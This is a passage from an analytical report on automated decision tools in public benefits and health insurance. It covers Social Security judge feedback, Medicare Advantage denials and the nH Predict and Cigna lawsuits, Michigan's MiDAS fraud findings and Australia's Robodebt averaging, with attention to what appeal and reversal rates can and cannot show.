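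Lighter caseloads are a weaker explanation for the change GAO measured. The hearings backlog grew from about 705,000 cases in 2010 to 1.12 million in 2016 before falling. But the SSA limited how many cases it gave the fastest judges. Ray and Sklar set one of those limits, at 960 a year, because they found that quality dropped significantly above it. Falling caseloads could have mattered more after 2016. The Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* reports that by fiscal 2025 the average hearing case took 265 days, which the agency said was the shortest time in two decades.

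Nobody ran a trial that could separate these causes. The SSA could easily have sent the new feedback to a random half of the judges for a year and compared their later decisions with the other half's. GAO found in 2017 that the SSA had five kinds of review for hearing decisions, spent at least $11 million a year on them and had never evaluated whether they worked.

### Would closer agreement mean better decisions?

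Suppose two judges each decide 100 claims, and 60 of the claimants before each judge are entitled to benefits. The strict judge approves the 50 strongest claims and wrongly refuses ten people. The generous judge approves the 70 strongest and wrongly pays ten. If the generous judge becomes as strict as the other, the gap between their approval rates disappears, but they still make 20 mistakes in 200 cases, and all 20 are now disabled people wrongly refused benefits.

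This possibility is worth taking seriously because the clearest change was a fall in the number of generous judges, and the Division of Quality had mostly been checking approvals. Those checks filled a gap, but a judge who hears mainly about overly generous approvals may also start refusing people who qualify.

There is some evidence that quality improved. Ray and Lubbers cite the inspector general's finding that the share of decisions with quality problems fell from 66% in 2010 to 28% in 2013. The figures come from the audit of fast and generous judges, so they do not describe judges in general. They also cover only approvals, so it is unclear whether the same judges were wrongly refusing more people by 2013.

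GAO asked the SSA to publish measures of how accurate and consistent its judges' decisions are, but by August 2024 the SSA had decided not to make its measures public. Outside researchers therefore cannot use them to check whether the judges' decisions became more accurate as their allowance rates moved closer together.

### What is still in use

The SSA disbanded Ray's data analysis team after he and Sklar left their posts, though by then it had created a central office for data science. In 2016, it cut back two of its five kinds of review because it needed the staff to help decide claims faster. It later compared the reviews and by 2022 had dropped one as a duplicate, while the Division of Quality continued to check hearing decisions.

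In 2025, SSA was still conducting focused reviews and checking draft decisions, according to its Office of the Inspector General, which did not test whether the agency's monitoring tools were effective. Judges and their staff also still had the How MI Doing website. The inspector general's description of the website mentions output, scheduling and processing times but not the agreement rate. The description may be incomplete, but the website was originally meant to show quality alongside speed.

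The Social Security Administration (2024) listed Insight in a January 2024 inventory as software that staff used for both hearings and appeals. The agency's current web page on AI, *Super intelligence at Social Security*, links to a newer inventory but does not itself mention Insight. The agency is still investing in similar tools. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes federal funding for SSA tools that will flag possible problems in the reasoning behind decisions and give staff feedback as they work.

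## Medicare Advantage: algorithm-assisted denials that few people appeal

Social Security uses Insight to check decisions that people have written. Some US health insurers use software earlier, to help process requests and bills before a doctor signs the refusal. Patients have sued several of these insurers, alleging that they let the software replace the doctor's judgment. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, most appeals succeed. But patients and their doctors appeal just over one in ten denials, so the success rate is weaker evidence about the insurers' accuracy than it first appears.

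### How an insurer decides a request

Insurers run Medicare Advantage plans under contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicare. These plans now cover more than half of Medicare beneficiaries. Almost every member needs prior authorization for some services, which means the insurer must agree the care is medically necessary before it will pay. Insurers mostly require this for expensive care, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires it for few services.

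Prior authorization can prevent waste. Patrick Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, cites a 2018 government estimate that Medicare had paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion for care that was not reasonable and necessary. But CMS pays insurers a set amount for each member, so they also save money when they refuse care that a member needs.

Suppose a hospital wants to move an 84-year-old with a broken hip to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. Her insurer is UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth handles such requests. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the process, describes the steps. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, can approve the request but can't deny it. If the coordinator can't tell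 whether the care is necessary, a doctor employed as a medical director decides. Once she has moved in, a coordinator periodically checks whether she still needs to be there, but only a medical director can end the coverage.

Insurers typically answer a request within about a day. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health policy group KFF, attributes this partly to AI and electronic systems. Insurers don't yet have to report which denials involved such software, though a bill in Congress would require it for Medicare Advantage. The national figures therefore combine denials that software influenced with those it didn't, so nobody outside the companies can compare the two.

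### Four million denials

Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). About a quarter of the denials were partial, as when an insurer approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

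That comes to about 471,500 appeals and 380,500 reversals. Nobody re-examined the other 3.6 million denials. The appeal data alone show only that, if everyone had appealed, the insurers would have reversed between 9.3% and 97.8% of their denials. The low figure assumes they would have upheld all of the other 3.6 million, and the high figure assumes they would have reversed them all.

Both extremes are unlikely. The appealed cases may be the strongest, because a busy doctor's office will probably appeal when the records clearly support the patient. If the unappealed cases are no stronger on average, the upper limit falls to 80.7%. But some people with very strong cases may be too ill to appeal. Even if only one in ten of the unappealed cases would have succeeded, appeals would have helped about 363,000 more people, nearly as many as they did help.

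A random sample of denials, appealed or not, gives a better estimate of how many are wrong. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2022), the US health department's internal auditor, sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked every file, and doctors checked some of them. The office estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed that year, so treating the reversal rate as the error rate would have overestimated it about sixfold. At a 13% error rate, 533,000 of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would have been wrong, well above the number that insurers reversed. But the rate may have changed since 2019, and nobody has published a comparable national sample for 2024.

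The auditors also found common causes, including a clear systematic error in which some insurers applied clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's coverage rules. A federal rule now forbids Medicare Advantage plans from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare in this way, starting with coverage in 2024.

The reversal rate for 2025 was lower, at 67%, and ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to over 90% at Centene. But these KFF figures cover only standard requests, not urgent ones, at six insurers with 69% of all members. KFF also weighted the insurers by number of members, not appeals, so Kaiser affects the average in proportion to its size, although its members appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024. The insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so the calculation for 2024 can't be repeated for 2025. The fall from 80.7% to 67% is therefore not evidence that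 first decisions improved.

### Missing paperwork and nursing care

Insurers attribute many reversals to paperwork missing from the original request. If the hospital forgets to attach the therapist's report for the woman with the broken hip, a reviewer may reasonably deny the request, and another may reasonably approve it when the report arrives with the appeal. AHIP says this happens frequently, and KFF accepts that it could explain some reversals.

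It is only a partial defence, because the inspector general's 2022 report also found that insurers had asked for documents they didn't need, and the patient waits for care whichever side made the mistake. If a missing report is the usual problem, the insurer could phone the hospital before issuing a denial.

In June 2026, the inspector general's office published two reports on care after a hospital stay. Both examined requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024. These insurers cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The table combines the reports' results, as given in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), with the national figures.

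| Type of request | Share denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Rehabilitation hospital, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% |

The nursing facility figures are the hardest for insurers to explain. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concludes that insurers initially refused some members care they needed, and raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. Missing paperwork could account for the 95% reversal rate only if it affected nearly every appealed case. Even so, by the same calculation as before, insurers might have reversed anywhere from 17% to 99% of these denials if everyone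 had appealed.

Initial denials delayed the care by an average of five to six days, KFF reports. Many of these patients would have spent the extra days in hospital, and many plans charge members for each day there.

The inspector general's staff also found that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. The residents' medical needs may differ, but reviewers may also share an assumption, such as that someone who lives in a nursing home already gets enough nursing. No single appeal would reveal such a pattern. The inspector general recommended that CMS find out the reason, and CMS neither agreed nor disagreed.

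### Why insurers reverse their own denials

In Medicare Advantage, the insurer that issued a denial hears the first appeal. If it upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, has no such automatic medical review when a private insurer manages the benefits, and neither do the Affordable Care Act Marketplaces, where people buy their own insurance.

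The inspector general has suggested that automatic outside review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to look harder at the first appeal, because someone else will check any denial they uphold. The 2025 figures fit this suggestion. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the Marketplaces.

The comparison is rough because these programmes serve different people who need different treatments. Comparing the same company across programmes is somewhat better. Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, but 54% in the Marketplaces and at most 48% in Medicaid. UnitedHealth is a counterexample, since it reversed 81% in Medicaid, which has no automatic outside review. Reversal rates also differ between services subject to the same outside review. Insurers reversed only 43% of appealed denials for stays in rehabilitation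 hospitals.

Insurers may also reverse a denial without reviewing it more carefully. A plan's star rating, which members can use to compare plans, suffers if the outside reviewer disagrees with the insurer. KFF notes that an insurer that expects few appeals might therefore prefer to give in to those who do appeal. This could help explain why UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials, as reported in Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. It could also explain why insurers defend more of their denials for long-term care hospitals, where traditional Medicare pays an average of $43,000 per stay, compared with $16,000 for a nursing facility.

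Automatic outside review probably helps people who appeal, either because their cases get closer attention or because insurers concede more easily. But it gives insurers little reason to improve their first decisions, because most denials are never appealed (88.5% in 2024). An insurer could protect its rating by reversing every appealed denial, change nothing else, and still avoid paying for the care of people who didn't appeal.

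### The dispute over nH Predict

In November 2023, the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth over a program called nH Predict. Lokken, who was 91, had fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Wendell Potter, a prominent critic of the insurance industry, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

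The program compares a patient with about six million others in a database. It estimates how many days she will spend in the nursing facility, how much she will recover there and what help she will need afterwards. The plaintiffs allege that the companies denied coverage by using these estimates in place of doctors' decisions.

In their complaint about nH Predict, the plaintiffs allege that 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People often quote the 90% figure as the program's error rate, but it covers only the denials that patients appealed. If both figures are right, fewer than two in every 1,000 denials were reversed on appeal, and the error rate among the 998 that weren't appealed is unknown. The plaintiffs may still be right that the program harmed many people, but the 90% figure can't establish that.

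UnitedHealth Group replies that nH Predict is a planning tool and that naviHealth does not use it to deny care. It says only the medical directors, about 122 doctors, can deny care on medical grounds, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the program. Care coordinators use the estimates to prepare for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging care at home.

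Coordinators also use the program's predictions to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient should stay. The program could therefore affect coverage even if no doctor saw its output. If it predicts a 17-day stay, a coordinator may schedule a review for day 16 and refer the case to a doctor, who ends the coverage. If the review had been on day 25, the same patient would have been covered for at least another week. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule using their clinical judgment. But naviHealth's internal documents, as Potter describes them, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's predictions, and staff who missed it risked discipline. A coordinator under that pressure would have good reason to refer patients to a doctor as soon as the predicted days were up.

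A Senate investigation in 2024 found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the program nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth adopted both together, so the increase doesn't show which was responsible.

The inspector general's nursing facility report found that naviHealth denied 14% of requests for admission in June 2024, compared with 11% for insurers' own staff and 9% for other contractors. Insurers later reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. But UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admissions in May 2023, and the figures don't cover decisions to end a stay, such as the one in Lokken's case. UnitedHealth also says that naviHealth does not use the program for rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals. Becker's reports that naviHealth denied 68% and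 73% of requests for those hospitals, respectively, again more than insurers' own staff or other contractors did. If UnitedHealth's account is correct, naviHealth's reviewers can deny a large share of requests without nH Predict.

No court has decided whether the program made coverage decisions. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken a promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required the company to hand over documents about the program's purpose, including whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and about how naviHealth evaluated its coordinators. UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the source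 code or the underlying data.

A verdict might not reveal how many patients lost care they needed. One of the plaintiffs' main arguments about money, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), is that members overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review by professionals. The plaintiffs could win on that basis even if most of the denials were medically correct.

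Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and aimed for a trial no earlier than December 2027. On 1 September, the court postponed one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

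### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The reporting on Cigna concerns a simpler system and a different group of patients. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) draws on internal documents and interviews with former executives to describe a process called PxDx. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor told the reporters. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to a summary of the reporting in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

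At that speed, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials. A Social Security judge who issues 500 decisions a year spends about the same time on 25 or 30 claims. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is accurate, the doctors were signing denials without reading the files. A program that compares the treatment on a bill with the diagnosis may still be right most of the time. But if someone had left a valid diagnosis off its list, the program would have refused payment to every patient with that diagnosis, and the doctors would have had no chance to notice.

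Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023. They allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) that Cigna denied claims in batches with "only superficial rubber-stamping by physicians", although it had told members that doctors would judge medical necessity. The plaintiffs belong to employers' health plans, not Medicare Advantage, and the dispute is about payment rather than permission for future care.

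Cigna calls the original reporting "misleading and inflammatory" and says the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denies that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal employee benefits law. Whether a doctor considered each case matters more than what Cigna calls the process.

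The court has not answered that question either. In March 2025 it dismissed the claim for the denied benefits, but let some plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests and competed unfairly. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence and asked for more time, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The judge had not yet considered whether the case could go ahead as a class action.

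### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Some states have responded by requiring a clinician to make the decision. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Insurers' software must also use information about the individual patient's circumstances, not only group data.

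Insurers can easily satisfy a requirement that a doctor decide, at least on paper. UnitedHealth says its doctors already make every medical denial, and doctors signed the Cigna denials too. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 goes further by requiring a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. To enforce it, a regulator would need to know how long the doctor had the file open and how often doctors disagreed with the software.

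These laws also miss many of the people most affected. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, which is why Judge Tunheim dismissed many of the claims against UnitedHealth. States also have little power over health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work.

In 2025 Massachusetts required insurers to report their prior authorization decisions for each type of service. It then banned prior authorization for a wide range of care from in-network doctors and clinics, including some services, such as physical therapy, for which insurers had approved most requests. This is the kind of feedback the Social Security data team intended, and it also helps patients who would never have appealed. But approval data can only show where prior authorization is mostly unnecessary, not which denials were wrong.

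### Medicare's own trial of AI

The federal government is testing AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, began on 1 January 2026 in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. It covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. CMS has said that licensed clinicians, not machines, will make the final decision when a request does not meet Medicare's rules. CMS pays the companies running the reviews a share of the spending they prevent, so they too may gain from refusing care that a patient needs.

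Appeals will probably reveal little about how well the reviewers do their job. In 2022, patients and providers appealed only 6.4% of prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. CMS could learn much more by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of WISeR denials, as the inspector general's staff did with Medicare Advantage denials from 2019. If those doctors did not know what the software had recommended, CMS could also find out whether the companies' clinicians were correcting the software's mistakes or just approving them.

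## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: errors with and without staff involvement

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud with the help of a program called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The agency later re-examined the findings that people had not appealed, about 62,800, and reversed 70% of them. Nobody has done this for the millions of Medicare Advantage denials that patients did not appeal. The Michigan agency also reported separate results for findings the computer made alone and findings an investigator had handled. Comparing the two is a poor test of whether human involvement helps, but it does show which error the staff kept missing.

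### From a wage record to a fraud finding

MiDAS decided fraud cases by fixed if-then rules, though news headlines have called it artificial intelligence. Five claimants sued over it in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, whose December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how the system worked.

The program compared what claimants had told the agency with what their employers had reported. Employers gave a wage total for each quarter, and the agency asked them to break it down by week. If an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the total equally among the 13 weeks. Suppose a packer earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the other eight weeks while she collects benefits. MiDAS would record $500 in earnings for every week and flag her for possible fraud. Australia's Robodebt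 scheme used similar averaging.

The agency found that Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks and had been overpaid $362 each week. It demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount. Cole blamed the averaging. She later admitted fraud in a consent judgment during her bankruptcy, so it is unclear whether she had worked in those weeks.

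After flagging someone, MiDAS sent them a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question offered eight answers. If they chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or certified their claim, the program found intentional fraud, even if they had denied it in the first answer. It also found intentional fraud if they did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Michigan law requires proof of intent, which MiDAS could not assess.

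Many people had little chance to reply. The program examined claims up to six years old, so some questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped collecting benefits. Claimants who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud. The agency wrote to the others at their last known address, and kept writing there even after the post office returned its letters.

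### Correcting the usual figures

The error rates people often quote for Michigan's system mix results from two different reviews. The quoted rates are 93% for about 22,000 fraud findings that the computer made alone and 44% for about 31,000 made with some staff involvement.

In the first review, which became public in December 2016, the state examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 31,000 are the remaining cases, which nobody had yet reviewed. The 44% comes from the agency's final review and applies to a smaller group of 22,589, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The table includes an interim result from May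 2017, taken from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

| Review | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim review, some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final review, computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

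The proper comparison is therefore between 85% and 44%. The 93% figure is correct for the first batch, but that batch was not typical. If the 40,195 findings include the whole batch, about 74% of the other computer-only findings were reversed.

According to the agency, most of the reversals in the final review involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. The 85% reversal rate therefore does not mean that 85% of these people had been paid correctly. Wrongly finding fraud was still a serious error, because it could turn a $5,000 debt into a $25,000 one.

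### Did the staff catch errors?

The error rate was about half as high when an investigator took part, but that doesn't show how many errors staff caught. Suppose MiDAS flags 1,000 people, 850 of whom have not committed fraud. If staff clear 732 of the 850 and confirm the 150 real cases, they have caught 86% of the errors, and 44% of the remaining 268 findings are wrong. But the rate would also be 44% if staff cleared nobody and received stronger cases, of which only 44% were wrong. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how many flags staff dismissed, and the agency's published results cover only the findings it issued.

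The computer-only cases probably had a higher reversal rate partly because more of them involved claimants who hadn't responded to the agency, whatever the investigators contributed to the other cases. The agency said that the cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). A claimant who responds can explain herself, and the agency cannot find fraud on the ground that she failed to respond. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the examiners who redid the cases overturned every finding that rested on a failure to respond. Federal officials had found that most of the fraud cases they looked at rested on such a failure.

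By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 findings with staff involvement, and in 72% of those the original decision had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Another 15% were reversed because the agency got new information after reaching the claimant, and 7.5% because of information that had arrived too late for the first decision. About a third of all the staff-assisted findings reviewed by then were therefore reversed because of averaging. Staff may have caught many one-off mistakes, but they let this systematic error through thousands of times.

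Some of those people may have worked while claiming benefits, but the original findings lacked evidence. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging as proof of fraud, so the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which the agency often had trouble getting.

An employee who opened one of these files in 2014 would have seen the same averaged wages MiDAS had used, and would have needed the employer's payroll records to know they were wrong. Agency policy also supported the averaging. The agency had accepted a recommendation from CSG Government Solutions, the contractor that managed the project, to average wages when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible account of their earnings.

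### What "involvement" could mean

MiDAS moved each case through a series of stages and recorded an employee's username if a person had advanced it, or the word "batch" if the program had. Staff could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire. They could also make the fraud decision, but they used the same decision trees as the program.

An agency employee typed in the answers that Hyon Pak had given on paper two years earlier and opened fraud cases against him. About four hours later, "batch" had closed them. Another agency witness testified that she saw no sign of automatic adjudication in his case, which the judge found remarkable.

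Staff were much more involved in Michelle Davison's case. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived, and a later notice came back undelivered. She then phoned to change her address to a homeless shelter. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and 17 days after the call it found her guilty of fraud. Employees' names appear beside every stage but one, and an examiner swore that he had decided the case and that his manager had approved it. Davison got the finding overturned in 2017, on a late appeal.

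The agency's count of automated findings depended heavily on how it defined "automated". At one point it estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings might have come from what an earlier group of plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication". In its final review, it counted 64% of the unappealed findings as resolved by computer. With such different figures for the automated share, a comparison between automated and human decisions can't be very precise. A controlled experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide in advance what each human reviewer sees and does.

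The agency also wanted its staff to be less hesitant to find fraud. CSG recommended automation to reverse a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because of the harsh penalty. That reluctance may have been protecting people who had made innocent mistakes. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* notes that the system MiDAS replaced had required human discretion and given claimants specific facts.

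### Appeals for people who never saw a notice

Claimants had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. In the final review, the agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved through appeals and 62,784 that were never appealed, an appeal rate of about 7%. The true rate may be higher, because in 2015 the agency took 8,500 cases back from the hearing system to review itself, and it is unclear where it counted them. If they were all appeals of fraud findings and were included in neither count, the rate would be about 18%.

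In US immigration courts, a judge's haste can both produce a wrong order and keep the person from appealing it. Michigan's system linked wrong findings and missed appeals more directly. Someone who had moved or stopped checking an old account missed the questionnaire, was found guilty by default, and then missed the notice of the finding for the same reason. So the people the default rule was most likely to accuse wrongly were among the least likely to appeal.

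Claimants who did find out often learned when the state took their tax refund. The law allowed late appeals for good cause, but the notices omitted this. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2019) alleged that agency employees told people it was too late to appeal even when they still had the right, and that the agency left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered.

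Not every missed notice was the agency's fault. Someone checked lead plaintiff Patti Jo Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails. Such differences between claimants were one reason the judge refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused. But even the right notice told claimants that they had misled the agency without explaining why the agency thought they had done so intentionally.

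Appealing on time did not always protect people either. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and he protested before the deadline. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 while the dispute was still open. In September the agency reviewed the information he had submitted and found that he had been eligible all along. It later returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) also describes Teddy Broe, who had stopped checking his account after his benefits ended. The agency first rejected his appeal as late, then reconsidered and cleared him.

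### Who noticed the pattern

Michigan Public (2015) reported that Steve Gray, an advocate for unemployed workers, saw honest people accused of fraud in "case after case after case" and traced the surge in accusations to about the time MiDAS started. He could compare many clients' stories, which a judge with a single file could not do. Claimants filed a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, in April 2015, and in July the state's Auditor General criticised the agency's handling of undeliverable mail.

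Agency staff had also warned their director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, and she switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 for that reason. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded", though it is unclear which director he had told. Geskey and a colleague had also investigated a suspicion that the agency was treating every overpayment as fraud. The colleague testified that they did not find that it was.

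In the first large count, staff had by September 2015 reviewed 7,328 cases the agency took back from the hearing system and confirmed fraud in 582, about 8%, according to FOX 17 (2015). Appeals had produced clear evidence of a systematic error, but only after someone added up the results, almost two years after MiDAS began. Even then, Moffet-Massey argued to the Department of Labor that federal rules did not forbid automatic decisions. In November the department formally found that the agency had broken federal law by, among other things, deciding intent without staff and sometimes estimating wages.

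The full re-examination took more outside pressure. After the 93% figure came out, Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, called on the state to review all the other findings (Michigan Public's *State review*, 2016). The Associated Press (2017) reported that Michigan also passed a law barring the agency from finding fraud without human verification. This requirement would not have helped Davison, since two employees had approved the finding against her. One lawyer told Metro Times that many of the abusive standards continued, but with people applying them instead of the computer. Two changes to the evidence probably did more to address the averaging. One was the federal ban, and the other was a promise in the *Zynda* settlement to collect wage records that staff could match to a particular week (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement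 in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

### How the Bauserman case ended

The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The refunds did not compensate people for what they had gone through, and Bauserman had sued the agency for damages in September 2015. The state argued that he had sued too late and that Michigan's constitution gave him no right to damages. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month deadline ran from the day the state first took someone's property, which meant that Bauserman and Broe had sued in time but a third plaintiff, Karl Williams, had not. In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy exists.

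Claimants fared worse in the federal case. In 2023 an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

Michigan settled with Bauserman's group for $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The agency accepts that computer errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people, but the settlement covered only some of those who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). Just over 3,000 people qualified (Bloomberg Law, *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI*, 2024). The judge congratulated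 the lawyers on recovering 100% or more for everyone the Supreme Court's limits allowed them to represent.

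## Australia's Robodebt: tribunals found the error and the programme continued

Australian tribunal members reviewing individual Robodebt cases found an error similar to the one in Michigan, where it took a count of thousands of cases to show how unreliable the fraud findings were. The members began rejecting the government's method in 2016, and in March 2017 one of them explained why it was unlawful. The government kept using it until November 2019.

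Robodebt was meant to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for its policy. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, later found that its main method produced inaccurate results and did not comply with social security law.

### How averaging created debts

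A person's benefit entitlement depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a much longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt, like Michigan's MiDAS, spread the longer total equally over the shorter periods, a method known as income averaging.

Suppose a shop worker earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no earnings. The program divides the A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and attributes A$1,000 to each, including the 13 in which she had no work.

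Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Earnings of $1,000 would reduce it by $450. The program would calculate an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. The department also charged a 10% "recovery fee", so she would be billed $6,435 even though she owes nothing.

Averaging can give the wrong answer for the many people on benefits who have irregular work. It can look reasonable because it gives the right answer for someone who earns the same wage all year. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission writes in Austaxpolicy that averaging is particularly unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

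For years before Robodebt, government staff compared benefit records with tax records and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, describes how compliance officers picked out the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt they stopped doing this, and recipients had to disprove the averaged figure. If recipients didn't reply, or the department found their explanation unsatisfactory, the department demanded the money. It could then reduce their current benefits, take their tax refunds or send debt collectors.

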